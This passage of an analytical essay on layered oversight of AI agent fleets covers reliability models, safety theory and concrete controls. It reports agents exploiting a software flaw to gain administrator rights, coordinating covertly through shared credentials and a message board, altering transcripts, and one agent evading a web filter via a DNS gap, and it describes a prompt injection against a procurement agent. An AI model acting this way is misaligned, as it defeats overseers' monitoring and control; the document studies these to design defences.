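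The objection does hold for kinds of effect nobody foresaw. A spending limit doesn't prevent a broken promise or the loss of a trade secret. Baum and colleagues would have the agent hand over unfamiliar or high-stakes cases, which helps if the agent waits for an answer before acting. But the agent first has to notice that the case is unusual. They cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled neatly prepared ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features when these were mixed with other information, as they usually are in office work.

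Stating a limit also does not ensure that it is applied. Baum and colleagues insist that a written instruction is only an intention unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. Knight's $2 million limit, which was not connected to any such mechanism, is a good example. Baum and colleagues also warn that documents and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. They conclude that an organisation should put off using a high-risk agent if no available mechanism can bind it to its instructions.

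Their account deliberately covers one person who supervises agents. They say it would need further work to cover an institution in that person's place or agents that negotiate with one another. In a company, the directors may approve "moderate" exposure, a manager may translate this into a limit of 2.5 million euros an hour, and an engineer may apply that limit to only one of two purchasing systems. Each of them can believe the limit works, even though it does not cover the second system.

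### Holding actions back and undoing them

When no one can state a good limit in advance, a company can still give itself time to respond by holding an action before it takes effect. If it needs four hours, a four-hour hold is long enough even for a contract that becomes final on signature, but someone has to examine the contract during the hold, or any harm is only delayed.

The cost depends mainly on how many actions the company holds. Suppose that 5% of suppliers' quotes expire during a four-hour hold and that each replacement costs 3% more. With 10,000 orders a day of 400 euros each, holding all of them would cost about 6,000 euros a day. Holding only the 200 that go to new suppliers would cost about 120 euros a day if they were of average size, but the saving is only worthwhile if those are the right orders to hold.

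For some work, speed is the reason to use an agent at all. An agent that shuts out intruders would be useless if each of its actions waited four hours. Instead of delaying such actions, the company can try to make them reversible. It can allow the agent to suspend an account but not delete it, or to accept an offer only if the terms allow cancellation within a day. Suppliers may charge for that right, and the company can't take back information once it has been sent outside.

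### The harm that automatic stops can do

Software can detect a problem, decide how to respond and act within seconds, matching the agents' own speed, but it will sometimes stop agents that were doing nothing wrong. A stop is worthwhile on average if the probability that the alarm is right exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the stop and *L* is the loss it prevents if the alarm is right. If a stop costs 50,000 euros in late deliveries and would prevent a loss of 10 million, the break-even probability is 0.5%, so even an alarm that is right one time in a hundred justifies stopping the agents. If a hospital's agents order blood, patients could die because of a false stop, and the same alarm would not be accurate enough.

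Stopping the agents can also cause a new problem. If the purchasing fleet halts for four hours, about 5,000 orders worth 2 million euros pile up. If the agents release them all in the first hour after restarting, together with the usual 500,000 euros of new orders, they reach the limit of 2.5 million exactly. Some agents may also have reordered parts because the first delivery had not arrived, which would push the fleet over its limit and stop it again, even though the original fault had gone. Eslami and Yu are concerned with this kind of interaction between switching and delay. Slowing the agents to their normal rate would often be better than halting them, and the company should test the restart as well as the stop.

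### Slow harm can also outrun a board

Defenders of layering can argue that most strategic harm still develops slowly, since companies usually lose a market, a set of skills or their independence from a supplier over months. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much strategic harm is slow, and rare fast harms may account for much of the total damage.

Layered oversight can also fail when harm develops slowly. In the example of the supplier whose share of orders kept rising, a board that met at the end of the quarter would have learned of the rise about eight weeks after the share passed the safe limit. No agent acted quickly, but the board would still have been too late because it needed more time to respond than it had, just as it would in a failure that lasted 45 minutes.

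Speed therefore matters only relative to the response the organisation has prepared. Spending limits, holding periods and cancellation rights act like the thick walls in Simon's building by keeping a fast event inside one department until a slower level can deal with it. Layered oversight can work for agents that act in seconds if the organisation has put such safeguards around the effects it cannot tolerate.

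Layered oversight fails when an action is immediately irreversible, no metric captures it and nobody thought to require approval for it. An example is an unusual promise in an e-mail to an important customer. Responding faster would not help at any level. The organisation can only decide beforehand whether to let the agent send such e-mails at all, and accept that it will sometimes decide wrongly.

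## When the levels fail together

Most agent failures can be caught at only one of the three levels, because the other two lack the evidence or the standard to recognise them. Even where several checks cover the same failure, a single fault may disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Redundant and complementary layers

Two layers are redundant if they look for the same failure, as when a program and a buyer both check an order for an inflated price. They are complementary if they look for different failures, as when the buyer checks single prices and the head of purchasing checks whether the error rate is rising. Only redundant layers can multiply protection against a failure, because it has to get past each of them. A complementary layer lets the organisation detect more kinds of failure but doesn't add a second check for any of them.

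The operational, management and strategic levels mostly complement each other. The table shows invented miss rates for three failures at the company with 200 purchasing agents.

| Failure | Operational level misses | Management level misses | Strategic level misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order at ten times the normal price | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| The share of overpriced orders rises from 1.0% to 1.2% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
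| One supplier's share of orders rises to 70% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A manager who assumed that each of the three levels misses 10% of every kind of failure would expect only 0.1% of failures to get past all three. The true figures in this example are 60 to 100 times higher, even though every level does its own job well.

### Three checks that each miss one fault in ten

Suppose that three checks really do test for the same fault and that each misses 10% of cases. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from one cause that makes all three miss the same faults. That cause alone lets 2% of faults through. Each check also misses another 8% for reasons of its own, but all three miss the same fault this way in only about 0.05% of cases. The total is about 2%, roughly twenty times the rate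 for independent checks. If the purchasing agents place one harmful order each working day, the company would overlook one roughly every 49 working days instead of one every 1,000.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines β as the fraction of an item's failures that have a shared cause. If *q* is the share of faults that each check misses and *n* is the number of checks, then approximately:

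share that all checks miss = β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)^*n*

The table gives the number of faults missed out of 10,000 when *q* is 10%.

| Number of checks | β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 181 | 264 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

With a β of 20%, a fourth check catches only five more faults in 10,000. Jones (2025) similarly points out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy can reduce the failure probability of NASA's equipment below the probability of a common cause failure.

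The model has only one more parameter than the independent case, which makes it easy to use but crude. It assumes that a cause affects either one item or all of them, so it cannot represent a fault that makes only two of three checks fail. It treats the items as identical, although a buyer and a program miss different things at different rates. Rausand also criticises it for holding each item's total failure rate constant, which means that a lower β implies more independent failures, even if an engineer has removed the shared cause altogether. Engineers developed the model for equipment that breaks, so applying it to overlooked orders is an analogy.

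A β of one fifth is high by the standards of equipment. According to Rausand, a checklist of about 40 questions in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. Jones says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. With a β of one tenth, the three checks would still miss 1.1% of faults, eleven times as many as if they were independent. Engineers lack the operating data to estimate such values for software, which is partly why Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*.

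Checks can fail together without sharing a component if the same cases are hard for each of them to catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands offers rough evidence of this. Of 1,053 commands, the human testers approved 910 and the automatic reviewer allowed 116. If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both, but 110 did. The excess is small, though chance alone would seldom produce it. The testers and the program shared no software, so one explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to almost any reviewer.

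### Reason's Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) presents the model as part of a "system approach", which he contrasts with a "person approach" that concentrates on the unsafe acts of front-line staff. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a text for emergency doctors, explains that some holes are active failures by people in direct contact with the patient. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing, that come from how an organisation designs or manages its work.

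If the holes were in random places, the slices' failure rates could be multiplied together, as with three independent checks. But latent conditions can put holes in several slices at once. PSNet, an American website on patient safety, reports that in health care the slices line up "distressingly" often, more than they would if the holes were independent. It attributes this to widespread problems such as badly designed work schedules, and warns that sometimes only one slice remains between a patient and serious harm. It gives no figures, so this is an informed judgement.

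An organisation with AI agents can have shared conditions of this kind in its records, choice of models, division of responsibility, reporting and commercial targets. The evidence that each causes several levels to fail at once varies widely in strength.

### Shared records and shared models

Buyers, managers and directors may all depend on the same log. Suppose the purchasing system records an order as "delivered" whenever the agent reports a delivery. If the goods have not arrived, the buyer's screen, the manager's dashboard and the board's summary will all contain the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

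Industrial plants provide firm evidence for this mechanism. In an example from Rausand's slides, two pressure sensors share a tap, so both fail if solids plug it. The engineer Nancy Leveson describes a subtler case in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to open and received a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that the valve had power. The evidence for agents is thinner, since the changes that OpenAI's agents made to their transcripts were small and probably did not delay detection.

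Automatic reviewers may also share a model with the agents they check. If that model misunderstands a contract clause, the agent may wrongly accept the clause and the reviewer may approve the decision for the same reason. Telukunta and colleagues call this "monoculture risk" and write that shared base models correlate failures between agents that look independent. They base this on a review of large deployments and do not measure how strong the correlation is. Some correlation is still likely, because Rausand lists "same software" and "same design" among the typical reasons why several items fail together. For an agent and its reviewer, β (the fraction of failures that have a shared cause) will depend on the task, and a company can estimate it only by giving both of them the same planted errors.

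### When each level relies on another

People may check less carefully if they believe someone else will check too. Suppose a buyer working alone misses 10% of bad orders. The company adds a second buyer, both relax, and each now misses 40%. Even if their misses are independent, 16% of bad orders get past both, so the company was safer with one buyer. In this example, two buyers are worse than one if each misses more than about 32%, the square root of 10%.

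Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The evidence that it affects the oversight of AI is mostly indirect. Gaube and colleagues identified the risk in a template exercise about a hiring process, and they did not observe overseers at work. Anthropic and Irregular may each have left the review of their test records to the other, but neither has said so. Leveson reports a related problem in aerospace, where overconfidence in redundancy played an important part in accidents such as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket.

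Diffusion of responsibility between levels can be harder to notice than diffusion between two buyers, because people at one level rarely see the work done at another. A board may assume that managers examine unusual contracts, while the managers assume that the legal department does. If the company has only complementary layers, each assumption leaves some kind of failure unchecked.

### How weak signals disappear on the way up

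Each level summarises what it reports to the next and usually drops the uncertain items first, so a warning can disappear without anyone writing anything false. An engineer might write that two agents seem to be exchanging messages and that she cannot explain why. Her manager then reports "some unusual activity, under review", and the quarterly paper records no major incidents.

Teams that discard weak signals one at a time can also lose evidence that would be strong in combination. Suppose the initial probability of a serious fault in the agents is 1 in 1,000, and three teams each notice a different sign that is five times as likely if the fault exists. One sign raises the probability to about 0.5%. All three together raise it to about 11%, if they are independent. If each team reports only problems it considers at least 5% likely to be serious, none of them will report anything, and nobody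 will combine the signs.

There is good evidence that warnings get lost on the way up an organisation. Two examples are the alleged handling of Blue Bell's listeria results and the early sightings of the message board at OpenAI. Both cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they do not show how often weak signals get lost or how many of them would have been worth keeping.

Anthony recognised that filtering also has a purpose. A head of purchasing who forwarded every oddity would make the important ones harder to find. It is better to keep the weak signals from different teams in one place, without necessarily sending them to the board, so that someone with a view of all the agents can compare them.

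### Commercial pressure and Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

A company that wants to save money may put pressure on all its levels at the same time. The executives ask for lower purchasing costs, the head of purchasing cuts the number of buyers, and the remaining buyers approve orders more quickly. The check at each level weakens in the same quarter and for the same reason.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the classic account of this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, companies and managers to the staff who handle a dangerous process. Laws, policies and plans pass downwards, and each level interprets them for its own circumstances. Observations, logs and incident reports pass upwards. Rasmussen treats the hierarchy as a control system, and adds that no such system performs better than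 its "measuring channel", the information it receives about what is actually happening.

People within this hierarchy have some freedom in how they work, and they keep trying small variations. Management rewards lower costs and staff prefer less effort, so the variations that survive push the work towards the limit of what is safe. Having several layers of defence can make this drift harder to notice, because breaching one has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. A buyer who stops reading orders, for example, will see no consequence as long as the automatic reviewer catches the bad ones. The defences therefore tend to decay, until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour triggers an accident.

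Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had separately decided on loads, passenger numbers, schedules, crew patterns and docking. Each was trying to work cost-effectively, and none could see how their decision combined with the others. Leveson describes a similar history at the Bhopal chemical plant, where the company cut staff, postponed maintenance and did away with refrigeration before the 1984 disaster.

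These investigations are strong evidence that pressure can weaken several defences together, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because researchers seldom study firms that came under the same pressure and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, but it cannot confirm Rasmussen's assumptions because it is built from them. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them. It is plausible that this happens at all three levels of a company at once, but their paper does not test it.

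### Leveson's objection and the warning that nobody acts on

*Hot cheese* reports criticism that Reason's Swiss cheese model is too simple and static, then proposes a more flexible version. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) rejects the underlying idea. She classes the model with the domino model as a linear chain of failure events, in which one thing fails, then another, and the obvious remedy is to add a barrier.

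One of her reasons is that an accident can occur when no part has failed. Programmers at an English chemical plant had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged if any fault occurred. A gearbox signalled low oil just after the computer had added a catalyst to the reactor and started to increase the cooling water. The computer left the controls unchanged, so the water stayed low and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented this, because the computer did what was specified. The purchasing agents' growing dependence on one supplier is the same kind of problem, since every order passes every check.

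She also argues that investigators have too much freedom in choosing which barrier failed. For a single link in the events before a 1995 air crash in Colombia, she lists seven plausible explanations, from the pilot's haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases.

Building on Rasmussen, Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether those constraints hold. Following Ashby, she gives four conditions for control: the controller must have a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out what state it is in. Under this approach, an accident investigator asks which constraint somebody failed to enforce, and why.

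This approach best explains warnings that people see but do not act on. In the Swiss cheese picture, such a warning is one more hole, which explains little because the slice did detect the danger. Leveson's analysis of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger separates information that never arrived from information that the organisation handled badly. NASA had data from earlier launches showing that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the boosters, and engineers had voiced concern about the seals in cold weather. The reviews before each flight were supposed to ensure that somebody resolved such concerns, but they did not.

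Her four conditions help locate the failure in other cases. After the alert of 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders could see what the agents were doing, so they probably lacked the third condition, a good enough model of how the agents behave.

Rasmussen's account is still needed to explain why people tend to err in the same direction. Stopping work has an immediate downside, whereas letting it continue has usually done no visible harm before. Investigators can fit almost any accident into either theory afterwards, so both are more useful as lists of questions than as predictions. Telukunta and colleagues found that most agent failures cross layers, but this does not settle the matter either, because their layers are not levels of management.

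### Making the checks less alike

The beta-factor model suggests that making checks more different from one another often reduces missed faults more than improving each check does. Three checks that miss 10% each, with a β of 20%, together miss about 2% of faults. Halving each check's misses to 5% reduces this to about 1%. Keeping each check's misses at 10% but reducing β to 5% reduces it to about 0.6%.

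One way to detect a shared error is to use independent evidence, meaning records that neither the agents nor their software can alter. A buyer could compare the agents' orders with suppliers' invoices, bank statements and a count of the goods in the warehouse. If all three agree with the purchasing system, a shared error in the system's log is unlikely. These checks cost money, and they can be slow because an invoice may arrive weeks after the order. An accurate invoice also does not show whether the agent ordered what the employee had asked for.

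A company can also use a reviewer from a different developer than the agent's, which may be the better choice even if it is less capable. With a β of 20%, two similar reviewers that each miss 10% of an agent's bad orders together miss 2.6%. Replacing one of them with an independent reviewer that misses 20% lowers this to 2%. The replacement helps as long as it misses less than about 26%. Models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text, however, so the company should not assume that their errors are independent. Jones recommends using parts with different technologies and manufacturers, but notes that shared vulnerabilities and outside events can still disable them all.

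Adding reviewers also creates new problems. If each of two reviewers flags 1% of harmless orders and either can stop an order, the company could have nearly 200 false alarms a day instead of 100. It also needs a rule for when they disagree, and that rule may be wrong. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems engineers found in flight tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

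### Beer's channel past the hierarchy

Different reviewers do not help if a middle manager fails to pass on a correct warning. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer proposed a solution in his Viable System Model, which describes how organisations control themselves. Routine information is condensed as it passes through the levels, but a severe signal takes a separate route. Telukunta and colleagues describe this "algedonic" channel (from the Greek for pain and pleasure) as bypassing the hierarchy and reaching an accountable authority unfiltered. An engineer who found agents with administrator rights could use it to alert an executive directly, even if her manager thought the matter could wait.

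The channel addresses both the loss of weak signals and the pressure on managers to keep work going. Evidence that it works is harder to find. O'Grady, Rouse and Gunn (2010) praise Beer's model in *Synthesizing management control frameworks* for covering several levels of control and the communication between them, but they compare frameworks and do not study companies that use a bypass.

The main objection is that people or software can flood the channel. Suppose a company has 20 teams and one real emergency every two years. If each team sends one mistaken signal a year, the executive receives 20 false alarms, which is tolerable. If each sends one a month, the executive receives 240 a year, almost one every working day, and will probably start delegating them to the managers the channel was meant to bypass. A real emergency can also flood the channel, because a fault shared by all the agents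 may set off hundreds of alarms within minutes.

Raising the threshold for using the channel reduces the number of signals, but it brings back the filter, because staff will not send a warning they misjudge as minor. To avoid relying entirely on their judgement, a company can have software automatically report a short list of events, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights or reaching a system outside the company, and merge repeated alarms into one. The list covers only foreseen dangers, so staff still need the right to use the channel for anything else that alarms them.

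## Which controls suit each level

Controls on a company's agents range from a spending cap in the purchasing system to a list of decisions that the board reserves for people. A company should usually put each control at the lowest level that has the evidence and authority to operate it and can respond quickly enough. The level above should set the control's limits and check that it works. Telukunta and colleagues take a similar principle from Stafford Beer, under which each team runs the complete oversight loop for its own agents, within bounds the enterprise sets.

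### Testing the rule on known failures

The rule fits both Knight Capital and the supplier whose share rises to 70%. In each case executives have to judge how much the company can risk, but the resulting limit belongs in software that every order passes through. Knight's $2 million limit could not stop any orders, which is one reason for the level above to check the control.

In the case of OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, the on-call staff had the evidence and enough time, but advised against stopping the run. The rule is therefore incomplete unless "evidence" includes a standard for judging it. A company that expects on-call staff to stop agents should give them written criteria for when to do so.

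The rule has an exception when the lowest level has an interest in the result. For example, if a team's agents lose some of their freedom when errors rise, somebody outside the team should count the errors. No level can respond in time to some actions, such as an e-mail that gives away a confidential plan, so the company has to hold them for review or forbid them.

Organisations can easily neglect to check that a control works, because a broken control often looks the same as one that has not been needed. Telukunta and colleagues suggest measuring the oversight itself, for example how often staff meet escalation deadlines, how well they perform in drills and how good their approvals are.

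### Operational controls: permissions, limits, approvals and stops

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions that its current task needs. An agent that reorders printer paper can read the price list and order from approved suppliers, but it cannot create a supplier or release a payment. Software outside the model has to check permissions at each request, because the model may misread an instruction in its prompt or follow one written by an outsider. Telukunta and colleagues describe a prompt injection attack, in which a procurement agent reads a document containing hidden commands. The commands tell the agent to write false entries into a memory it shares with other agents, which then act on those entries. An agent without permission to write to that memory cannot pass the attack on in this way.

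The events at OpenAI show both the value and the limits of least privilege. OpenAI had given many agents a shared credential for downloading software from Artifactory, its internal software store. In May, agents used this credential to leave each other notes, without exploiting any flaw. A credential that allowed only downloads would probably have prevented this. In June, however, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to exchange the shared credential for one with administrator rights, which shows that limits on a credential can fail when the software that enforces them is flawed.

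Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. If 50 of the fleet's 10,000 daily orders need an extra permission and each request takes six minutes to handle, staff spend five hours a day on these requests. They may then be tempted to grant broad permissions to save time.

Spending and rate limits cap what agents can do within a given period. Telukunta and colleagues would apply them at the gateway, the software that agents' requests pass through, rather than in the prompt. The purchasing fleet's limit of 2.5 million euros an hour, which is set to match a four-hour response time, would contain a sudden burst of orders even if nobody understood its cause.

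Neither the agents nor a buyer in a hurry should be able to raise the spending limit, because a higher one could let the company lose more than the board has accepted. The main drawback is that the limit may block a large legitimate purchase at a bad moment, such as after a fire at a supplier's factory.

Approval beforehand suits actions that the company cannot undo. In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) gives the example of a finance agent that can prepare a $75,000 payment, but the system must not send the payment instruction until someone with enough authority has approved it. A log can prove afterwards that a payment went out without approval, but Sure points out that this does not amount to control. He proposes testing the control by replaying an attempted action under changed conditions. If the company withdraws the approver's authority and the same payment still goes through, the approval step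 does not work. Sure offers this as a framework and reports no results from companies that use it.

Reviewers who see too many requests stop reading them, so the company has to choose carefully what needs approval. Requiring approval only for the 200 daily orders to new suppliers would occupy about two buyers, at five minutes per order.

Automatic blocking stops actions that break a fixed rule or that software flags as dangerous. Telukunta and colleagues propose a design much like Claude Code's auto mode, with a reason for each refusal and a handover after repeated failures. They warn that a long record of refusals can lead the agent to retry many times, and suggest removing old failures from the text it sees. The company should keep the full record elsewhere, since repeated attempts to get past a block are among the best warnings an overseer can get. Blocking does little harm if the agent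 can finish the task in another permitted way, and more if each false alarm delays a delivery.

If blocking fails, someone has to halt the agents. Stop authority gives on-call staff the recognised right and the technical means to do this without asking a manager, which avoids the delay of escalation. Staff will occasionally stop agents by mistake, and the company must accept this without blaming anyone who acted in good faith, or staff will go back to asking first. Restarting is less urgent than stopping, so the company can require a more senior person to approve it.

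### Management controls: a register, audits and separated duties

An agent register lists every agent and the person responsible for it. It should also record the model version, the credentials, the systems the agent can reach and the date of the last review. Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic task for a provider under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of its agents' external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A register helps prevent agents with working credentials from being forgotten, and responders can use it to find out whom to call at night. It goes out of date quickly unless the company refuses credentials to any agent that is not on it.

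The register can also record how much freedom each agent has. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose a scheme for this at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate what an agent can technically do separately from what the company allows it to do. The table applies their five levels of permitted autonomy to purchasing.

| Level | Person's role | Example in purchasing |
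|---|---|---|
| A1 | "Hands on" | A buyer asks the agent to look up a price |
| A2 | "Instructions on" | The agent recommends a supplier and the buyer places the order |
| A3 | "Eyes on" | The agent places orders under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse them |
| A4 | "Mind on" | The agent places orders within limits set beforehand, and nobody supervises each one |
| A5 | "Mind off" | Agents run purchasing under a policy that the company has authorised |

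A reviewer starts at the highest level the agent's capability allows and moves down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. The 200 purchasing agents are at A4, at least for orders that suppliers will not cancel, so the scheme would require a much stronger justification for them. A company could also allow the same agent A4 for standard parts but only A2 for two-year contracts.

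Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to one working agent, a data engineering tool that they deliberately restricted to less than it could do. This shows that a large company can use the scheme, but not that the scheme prevents failures.

Sampled audits can find problems that the automatic checks were not designed to catch. If a buyer reads 100 random orders a day at five minutes each, the audit takes slightly more than one full-time position. The head of purchasing can add orders with planted faults to measure how many the buyer misses.

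Correlating incidents means collecting minor oddities from different teams in one place and looking for a common cause. It addresses the failure of May to July 2026, when warnings about OpenAI's agents reached different teams. OpenAI is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs. With such a list, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it even if it thought the behaviour harmless. The control takes some of an analyst's time each week, plus the time every team spends on reports that uncover no problem.

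Separation of duties prevents any one agent from completing a dangerous sequence of actions alone. If one agent creates supplier records and another pays suppliers, a fault in just one of them is not enough to pay an invented firm. Accountants have long applied this principle to employees. It protects less when both agents use the same model and read the same documents, because one command hidden in those documents may mislead them both. A person or a fixed rule should therefore handle at least one step. The handover slows the process, but the delay is usually tolerable for new suppliers.

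### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of mistakes a company will accept in a given period. Software engineers have used such budgets to decide how many faults a service may have before they stop releasing new features. Telukunta and colleagues extend the idea from whether a system is available to whether its decisions are good:

*B* = (1 − SLO) × *N*

*N* is the number of decisions, and the SLO (service-level objective) is the share of them that should be right. If the purchasing company wants 98.9% of its 50,000 weekly orders to be correctly priced, the budget is 550 overpriced orders a week. Telukunta and colleagues then make the agents' autonomy depend on the budget that remains:

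*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B* remaining at time *t*)

The function *g* never gives agents more autonomy when less of the budget is left. As mistakes accumulate, more of the agents' work goes to people for review, and once the budget has run out, the company stops extending their autonomy.

If the company applied this formula literally to a weekly budget, it would restrict its agents at the end of every normal week and lift the restrictions on Monday. At the normal rate of 100 overpriced orders a day, the fleet has used 400 of its 550 allowed errors by Thursday evening and has 27% left. The company should instead compare the errors so far with the share of the week that has passed, or check the total for the last five days. If errors are independent, that total would exceed 550 in about one week in 80 at the normal error rate, and in about 98% of weeks if the rate rose to 1.2%.

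The company must also be able to carry out the restriction. Its eight remaining buyers can check at most 768 orders a day at five minutes each. They could approve all 200 orders to new suppliers, but they could not approve a third of the fleet's orders. If the budget still runs out when the buyers are checking as many orders as they can, the company has to slow the agents down.

The budget has several other weaknesses that come from what it counts. Telukunta and colleagues include invented facts, policy breaches and cost overruns along with ordinary failures. If each counts as one error, a leaked contract uses as much of the budget as an overpriced box of pens, so the most serious failures need separate rules. If agents split each of 2,500 orders a day in two, the weekly budget would rise from 550 to about 688 without any improvement in their work. A team that reports its own errors honestly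 will lose autonomy sooner than one that doesn't look for them, which is a good reason for another department to count them.

Telukunta and colleagues say the mechanisms in their framework come from systems they have run at a very large company. They publish no comparison of agents with and without an error budget, so the effect of an error budget on harm is unknown.

### Strategic controls: reserved decisions, exposure limits and rehearsals

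Executives and directors can reserve some tasks for people. Sure writes that some actions should never go to an agent, but leaves each company to decide which. The purchasing company might reserve contracts longer than a year, the choice of a sole supplier and any change to the agents' own limits. Reserving these decisions addresses irreversible harm that metrics don't measure, and slows the gradual, unintended transfer of decisions to agents. The company gives up some speed and perhaps some good deals. The list works only if engineers remove the agents' permissions for those tasks.

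Limits on total exposure, such as the hourly spending limit and the 40% cap on one supplier's share, turn the board's tolerance for loss into numbers that software can apply. For the supplier that quotes 2% less than its rivals, holding its share to 40% of spending instead of 70% forfeits savings of 24,000 euros a day, or about 1.6 million a quarter. The board can decide whether protection against the supplier's collapse is worth that amount.

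A pre-authorised stop lets on-call staff halt the whole fleet under conditions that executives have set in advance. If on-call staff at the purchasing company had 30 minutes to judge an alarm themselves, the response would take an hour and a half instead of four hours. In that time, the agents could commit 9.4 million euros at the highest rate the order caps allow, just within the 10 million that the board tolerates. Executives have to accept that staff will sometimes stop the fleet when the executives would have let it run.

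An independent audit can find a control that every level trusts but nobody has tested. Auditors should try to break the controls, such as by placing a fake order above the limit, because a document review would not have revealed that Knight's limit was unconnected. After the July incident, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. Such auditors need access to sensitive systems, and they come too rarely to catch a fault as it happens.

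Protected reporting lets employees take a warning past their managers without risking their jobs. It serves the same purpose as Beer's bypass channel, but also covers concerns about the managers themselves. Someone independent must investigate the reports, many of which will be mistaken.

Rehearsed shutdowns test whether a stop works and whether the business can cope with it. Telukunta and colleagues recommend drills in which engineers terminate agents, feed them false tool results or simulate the start of a chain of failures. The purchasing company could halt 20 of its agents for two hours, which would delay about 250 orders, and check whether any of them still made purchases. It should hold some drills at weekends. A small drill doesn't show whether the company could manage without all 200 agents, so the executives also need an occasional larger one.

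### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that combines an operational control with a decision its leaders made in advance. Its monitors examine the agents' reasoning, tool use and sequences of actions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of events.

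OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under OpenAI's wording, people have to carry out this pause, although some press coverage called it automatic. The company is working on a way to terminate evaluations if nobody answers the page.

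The two periods add up to as much as an hour, not counting the time a monitor takes to notice anything and the time needed to carry out the pause. An hour would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to move from one compromised machine to wide administrator access, but too slow at Knight, which built up its entire loss-making position in 45 minutes. OpenAI said in its statement on the Hugging Face incident that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which a rule that depends on people cannot do.

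Help Net Security reports that the rule covers all reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August OpenAI extended it to every use of its newer Astra model that involves tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

### What changes when continuing needs a justification

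Before the incident, runs at OpenAI seem to have continued by default. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody makes a case for continuing. The change matters only for alerts that are still unclear after 30 minutes.

| Result after 30 minutes | Real | False | If stopping needs proof | If continuing needs proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to be false | 0 | 80 | Continue | Continue |
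| Shown to be real | 1 | 0 | Stop | Stop |
| Still unclear | 1 | 18 | Continue | Pause |

Reversing the burden of proof catches one more real incident but causes 19 pauses. That is worthwhile if the incident would have done more harm than the 19 pauses do. The company can also reduce the number of pauses by diagnosing alerts faster. If staff could show within the half hour that 90 of the alerts were false, only 9 would remain unclear.

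Pausing work by default also gives the team that runs an experiment a reason to keep clear logs and have an expert available, since it loses nothing by neglecting either when work continues by default. But a team that wants to avoid a pause may argue that an alert was not severe, or call it false too readily.

The alert of 27 June shows why those definitions matter. It was accurate, but responders apparently judged the activity tolerable in a test of hacking skills. The new rule would have required a pause if the alert counted as severe and "false positive" means that the reported activity did not happen. If "false positive" means that the activity was harmless, the same staff could still have reached the same conclusion.

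### The rule in practice since August 2026

The best public evidence on the rule comes from an incident on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent had to find obscure information in a training exercise without internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent first tried to contact a public chatbot directly, but a web filter blocked the attempt. The agent then reached a chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. After a test question about France, it sent 18 more requests for help with its task.

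TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

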